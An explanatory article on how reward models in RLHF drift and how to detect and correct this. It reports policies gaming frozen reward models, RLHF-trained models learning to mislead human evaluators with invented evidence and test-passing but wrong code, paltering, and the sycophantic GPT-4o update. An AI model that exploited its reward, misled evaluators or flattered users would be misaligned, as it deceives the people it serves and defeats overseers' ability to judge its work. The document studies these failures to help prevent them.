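| Summaries | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

With MetaRM, old labels supported three or four rounds of improvement before results got worse. People also preferred MetaRM's best round to ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmless dialogue and 54% to 27% on summaries, though choosing the best round afterwards biases the comparison in MetaRM's favour.

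MetaRM widens the gap between two scores regardless of which response is better. The straight-line reward model already scores long summaries far apart and in the wrong order, and a steeper line would widen those gaps. Narrow gaps can also be correct, if the policy has converged on one good way of answering and its responses are about equally good.

### Labels from another model

Developers can also have a language model judge the current policy's outputs. Online AI feedback (Guo et al., 2024) does this throughout training, so the labels are always on recent responses. This removes the delay and most of the cost of human labelling, but the policy is now trained on the judge's mistakes. A consistent bias, unlike random mistakes, does not average out over many labels. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano to compare summaries, they noticed a slight preference for whichever summary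 came first. They could correct for this in their evaluation by showing each pair in both orders. A preference for confident wording would be harder to remove, because swapping the order wouldn't reveal it.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) combines many labels from a reward model with a few from a trusted source, called gold labels. The policy writes pairs of responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the result with DPO. At intervals, the method obtains gold labels for a small selection of recent pairs, usually those on which the reward model is least certain, and updates the reward model with those labels. So D2PO still needs some fresh judgements, but it uses them to improve the reward model's more numerous labels. In the experiments, the gold labels came from programs, GPT-4 or another reward model. On four artificial tasks, training used 1,000 to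 4,000 gold labels and 16,000 to 64,000 labels from the reward model.

In one of these tasks, the policy had to use as many words from a fixed list as possible. D2PO needed 100 new gold labels to reach a given score, while training on gold labels alone needed 300. D2PO showed no clear benefit on arithmetic, and its results on chat were mixed. It improved faster than the alternatives when the judge that supplied the gold labels also scored the chat responses, but it did not consistently do better on AlpacaEval, an independent benchmark. With GPT-4 supplying the labels, D2PO won 8.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons and training on gold labels alone won 6.4%. With a reward model called Eurus supplying them, D2PO won 6.3% and training on gold labels alone won 10.4%.

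Singhal and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own judge, so that it learned from its own labels as well as the gold ones. Training failed to converge on two of the four tasks. A separate reward model that learned only from gold labels was more reliable, probably because its mistakes didn't feed back into its own training.

### Training the policy and reward model together

For some tasks, an answer key is a cheaper source of trusted labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to update the reward model at every step of policy training. The policy writes 16 answers to a maths problem, the reward model scores each one after being given the correct answer, and the policy trains on those scores. A rule-based program then picks an answer that it marks as correct, and a language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result. The reward model trains to score the original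 above the rewritten version.

In a test, 96% of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats. Using it to reward the policy would therefore leave many correct answers unrewarded, but it is a good source of correct examples for the reward model.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with training on the program's verdicts and with training on a fixed reward model. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 38.5% on five maths tests before training. Its average fell to 24.8% with the fixed reward model, but rose to 42.2% with the program and 42.7% with Cooper. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 54.9% and reached 57.5% with the program and 58.0% with Cooper. Its average fell sharply with the fixed reward model, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives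 an average of 38.9% but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.

The collapse happened suddenly at around step 120, as the fixed reward model's scores rose to nearly 1. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which was also given correct answers, stayed reliable for 100 steps. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a 100-step run can end before a policy finds a weakness.

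Cooper beats the rule-based program by only about half a point. It would be more useful where a program can verify a few good answers but not score most of them. It can't yet help with preferences that have no answer key, such as which of two accurate summaries reads better. It also learns nothing from a problem if the program accepts none of the 16 answers. If a policy switched entirely to a trick that fools the reward model, there would be no correct answers to train on, so the updates have to come while the policy still produces some.

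Updating a reward model also leaves learners that store their experience with scores from the old version. PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel for training simulated robots from human preferences, rescores everything in the replay buffer whenever the reward model changes. Deep COACH could not do this because its stored feedback came directly from a person. Rescoring takes little compute and makes the stored rewards consistent with each other, but they are only as accurate as the new reward model. PEBBLE still uses new human preferences to improve that model. PPO has less need for rescoring because it discards its experience after a few updates.

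### Caution where reward models disagree

If developers can't correct the reward model, they can make the policy avoid outputs on which it may be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and used them as an ensemble. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

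R = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose the five models score one response at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The second response has the higher mean, 2.6 against 2.0, but its lowest score is 0, against 1.8 for the first. With λ at 0.5, the penalized score is 0.88 for the second response and 1.99 for the first. Both cautious rules therefore choose the first response.

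Coste and colleagues trained the ensembles on up to 46,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in some experiments reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then used the ensembles to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With these noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 75% over a single reward model. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not.

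Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also took a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality. An ensemble can thus let a policy move further from its starting point before its quality declines, even though no single member has become more accurate.

The ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. Five straight lines fitted to the same short summaries might have slopes between 2.8 and 3.2. At eighty words, they would predict qualities from about 11.5 to 12.9. The lowest prediction is still 11.5 points too high, and the disagreement is small compared with the error. Caution can also keep a policy from improving, because the members may disagree about a response that is unfamiliar but excellent.

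### Detecting drift

A reward model's accuracy on old test data is a poor indicator of drift. Hong and colleagues' reward model scored 89.4% on a standard benchmark, but when they froze it, the policy learned to exploit it. In Cooper, the updated version stayed at about 89.7% on the same benchmark while the policy trained with it improved steadily. The benchmark hardly distinguished the reward model that failed from the one that worked because it contained neither policy's latest outputs.

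The most direct check is to have people compare a small sample of the current policy's outputs and see how often the reward model agrees. Singhal and colleagues did this with gold labels. The accuracy of a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 labels fell to near 50% at some points in training, no better than guessing. Smaller declines are hard to detect. With 200 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, developers would need about 1,400 comparisons at each checkpoint.

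Even a clear fall in the reward model's accuracy is ambiguous, because accuracy also drops when the policy's responses become closer in quality, as in Bai and colleagues' later data. Developers can have two people label each pair, then compare how often the reward model agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. If both rates fall together, the pairs have probably become harder to judge. This check can't detect errors that the labellers share with the reward model.

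Measuring disagreement between reward models requires no new labels, so developers can do it on every batch. Disagreement is more informative if the models were trained on different labels, and more so if those labels cover different policies. For example, a straight line fitted to summaries of up to twenty words has a slope of 3, and another fitted to summaries of forty to sixty words has a slope of −1. They disagree about every pair of long summaries, so a developer would know that at least one of them is wrong. Two lines fitted to separate halves of the short summaries would agree with each other and both be wrong about long summaries. Splitting the labels also leaves each model with less data. Coste and colleagues avoided splitting because it made their reward models worse.

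Measuring the distance between old and new outputs doesn't require labels either. KL divergence is easy to compute for language models, but it becomes infinite if the new policy writes something the old one never would. It then can't distinguish a small change from a large one, so Wu and Choudhury chose the Wasserstein distance instead. If summaries grow from 0–20 words to 20–40, the Wasserstein distance in length is 20 words, and if they grow to 40–60, it is 40.

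But the straight-line reward model ranks every pair correctly after the first change and every pair wrongly after the second, and the distances don't show where between the two it starts to fail. A large distance can also be harmless, as it was for the sentiment policies in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Distance is therefore more useful for deciding when to check a reward model than whether to trust it. A developer could track distance and disagreement at every checkpoint and pay for a few hundred human comparisons when either rises sharply.

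## When the judges change or can no longer tell good from bad

A few hundred fresh human comparisons can show that a reward model is drifting only if the labellers judge well. Before relying on those comparisons, developers need to know whether the labellers' standards have changed and whether the outputs have become too hard to judge.

### Discounting labels by age

A labeller who gets used to a better model may rate the same summary lower but still rank two summaries the same way. Preference drift can reverse the ranking itself. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, suggest that new information, social influence or a change in who does the labelling might cause it. Ordinary DPO treats the resulting contradictions as noise and gives every label equal weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO, assumes that the reward can change over time and multiplies each label's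 loss by a weight that falls with the label's age:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present time step, t is the step at which the person made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label from step T − 1 has a weight of 1, and the weight halves with about every 13.5 additional steps of age. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in their experiments. In one, they spread 10,000 pairs of chat responses at random over 100 time steps. One reward model, PairRM, picked the better response in the early pairs, and another, ArmoRM, did so in the later pairs and in 500 test pairs that represented the present. The table shows how a γ of 0.95 changes the balance between the two standards.

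| Step at which the standard changed | Share of labels made under the new standard | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The researchers also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed. At 70% or less, ordinary DPO did as well as the new method. Above 70%, if the change came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old standard, and its accuracy on the test pairs could be up to 20% lower.

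Gradual drift gave similar results. Son and colleagues took survey questions on global issues and gradually shifted the preferred answers from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference.

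These experiments show that discounting works when standards change drastically, but not how often that happens. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that preferences drift during and after labelling, and that this is a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly, but he doesn't quantify the drift. In a test on helpful and harmless dialogue, Son and colleagues used the date of the change to set γ, but a developer who wants to discount old labels would have to guess it.

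Discounting also wastes labels if standards have stayed the same. With γ at 0.95, 10,000 labels spread evenly over 100 steps have an effective sample size of about 3,900. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in a test without drift, but accuracy might have fallen with a smaller dataset. In their theory, which allows for drift, the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only four times as many.

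Keeping every old label at full weight worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, where the judges' standards were stable. This approach is right when standards are stable and the old labels record mistakes that could return. If the judges would now reverse many of their old choices, discounting the old labels is right.

A real project may need both. If labellers have come to prefer bare lists to full sentences, their old choices about format are wrong, but their old rejections of summaries with the wrong date are still valid. Weighting judgments by age reduces the influence of both kinds. Developers could instead ask labellers to rejudge a sample of old pairs, along with some pairs from the previous week. If labellers reverse their old choices no more often than their recent ones, the reversals are probably noise. If they reverse mainly the choices about format, developers can relabel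 those and keep the rest.

### How much people miss

People find fewer flaws in the outputs of stronger models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had labellers look for flaws in summaries by five models of different ability. The labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, but in more than 30% of the strongest model's.

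Stronger models write better summaries, but people also miss flaws. In another test, labellers working alone criticised 54% of the best model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Labellers who also saw model-written criticisms found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Some of the model-written criticisms were invalid, but on these figures, labellers with help found fault with about half of the summaries that unaided labellers had not criticised.

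Giving reviewers more time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers came from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code, yet they caught far fewer bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame how short the reviews were, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

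Even with perfect judges, comparisons provide less information about correctness as mistakes become rarer. If 40% of a model's summaries contain an error, 48% of random pairs contain exactly one faulty summary, and the labeller's choice can teach the reward model to penalise the error. If only 5% contain an error, that share falls to 9.5%. In about 90% of pairs, both summaries are then correct, so the choice depends on something else, such as tone.

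### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training itself can make a model's errors harder to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every one of about 34 tests.

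The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's votes on chatbot answers. For the programs, they imitated human judges with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

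They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers they approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

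| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, but people approved them more often. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than guessing between two options. Less effort doesn't explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540).

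After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators' verdicts on the programs correlated with each other at 0.63, but with whether the programs were correct at only 0.49. Developers who measure only agreement between labellers could therefore overestimate the labellers' accuracy.

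All these verdicts were fresh, but those on the trained model were less accurate. If developers had used those less accurate verdicts as labels for another round of training, they would have rewarded many wrong answers for looking right.

### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. During training, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

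Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They gave both models the whole story and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the added reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. The researchers didn't test the newer model and the added reasoning separately.

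The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They argued that many developers cut off long inputs to save computation, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates human judges who don't have time to check a long source. The second argument is partly persuasive, because labellers often work under such limits. But a policy that isn't given the evidence has no honest way to improve its score, so the experiment can't show whether training would favour misleading answers when the policy could also have found correct ones.

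The criticism doesn't overturn all of the findings. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model for only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the remaining 28% of wrong answers. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a well-built pipeline.

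*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, over 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

### Help from written critiques

If labellers overlook flaws, another model can point them out. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques and showed some labellers eight critiques of each summary. These labellers found about 50% more flaws than those working alone and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

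People might also accept false criticisms, so the researchers had labellers write summaries and deliberately hide a flaw in each. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The proportion of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it.

Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, and it could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting and explaining flaws narrowed. Labellers would still not see the flaws that a model can detect but not explain.

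McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Contractors inserted bugs into code, described them, and ranked several critiques of the edited code. Because the contractors knew where a bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. On code with naturally occurring errors, other contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

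The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the response with the critique in view and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only responses in which the critic had reported a problem. Still, they suggest that a second contractor working without critiques misses many of the flaws that the first one missed.

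False alarms become a bigger problem as the policy improves. Suppose a critic catches 80% of faulty programs and reports a bug in 20% of correct ones. If 40 of every 100 programs are faulty, it raises 32 true alarms and 12 false ones. If only 5 are faulty, it raises 4 true alarms and 19 false ones, so most of the programs marked down by a labeller who trusts it would be correct. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their critic's rate of invented bugs was still quite high. They also did not test whether labels made with its help train a better policy, and they warn that a critic could add consistent biases.

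Introducing a critic halfway through a project also changes the standard labellers judge by. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, a critic's help lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 for summaries of the same quality. If developers mixed the two sets of ratings, summaries rated without help would appear better than equally good ones rated later. Developers would then have a good reason to discount the older ratings, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

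### Whether a critique expires with its flaw

Old written critiques stop being relevant more often than they become false. Suppose a labeller writes that a summary leaves out the meeting's new date. Once the policy includes the date in every summary, the criticism no longer applies to new outputs, but it is still true of the old summary and becomes useful again if the omission returns. The critique also states what was wrong, which a star rating doesn't, so a person or a model can check whether a new summary has the same fault.

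A critic trained on old critiques may still have trouble with new kinds of error. If it has seen only missing dates, it may not notice a summary that confidently gives the wrong date. There is some evidence that critics can generalise, since CriticGPT was trained mainly on code but also found problems in general assistant responses. But McAleese and colleagues note that deliberately inserted bugs differ from the mistakes that models naturally make.

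Inserting flaws does solve one problem, which is that a policy's own outputs contain fewer serious errors to criticise as it improves. When McAleese and colleagues left the code with inserted bugs out of the training data, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the critics trained without it were much worse. Contractors also checked that a current critic missed each new bug at least some of the time, and the researchers updated that critic twice during the project. Much of the final dataset therefore consisted of bugs chosen to fool earlier critics, yet it still produced a critic that outperformed the contractors.

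### When the policy shapes its own feedback

A deployed model affects who rates it, what they ask and what they come to expect, though developers usually treat the judges as separate from the model. Researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a learning system changes the data it will later learn from. Casper and colleagues discuss the problem in their 2023 survey of the limitations of RLHF.

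The shift can happen even if nobody changes their mind, because some users may leave. Suppose 600 users of a chatbot prefer agreeable answers and 400 prefer blunt ones. Agreeable answers win 60% of comparisons, so developers make the chatbot more agreeable. Half of the users who prefer bluntness then stop using it. Among the 800 who remain, agreeable answers win 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their lead in score rises from 0.41 to 1.10, so the next update favors them more strongly. Although the new labels are sincere, the older ones better represent the people the chatbot was meant to serve.

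*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes another way agreement can build up. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the policy against it makes the policy agree even with false premises. Newer labels from the same people would contain the same bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

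Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 2.0 and a flattering one at 1.5, while the user signal scores them at 0.5 and 1.5. If the user signal has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins 1.7 to 1.5. At 50%, the flattering answer wins 1.5 to 1.25. The order changes when the user signal's weight passes one third, even though the scores from both signals stay the same.

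Outdated feedback probably doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to stop the release. Before launch, a small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. So feedback on the current policy favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A flattering answer may please someone when they read it but harm them later, after they have acted on it.

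The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report any experiment that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes. OpenAI also said that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

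After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user tests looked good. A test that checks whether a model endorses a false claim doesn't depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer, so it can catch a fault that raises users' ratings.
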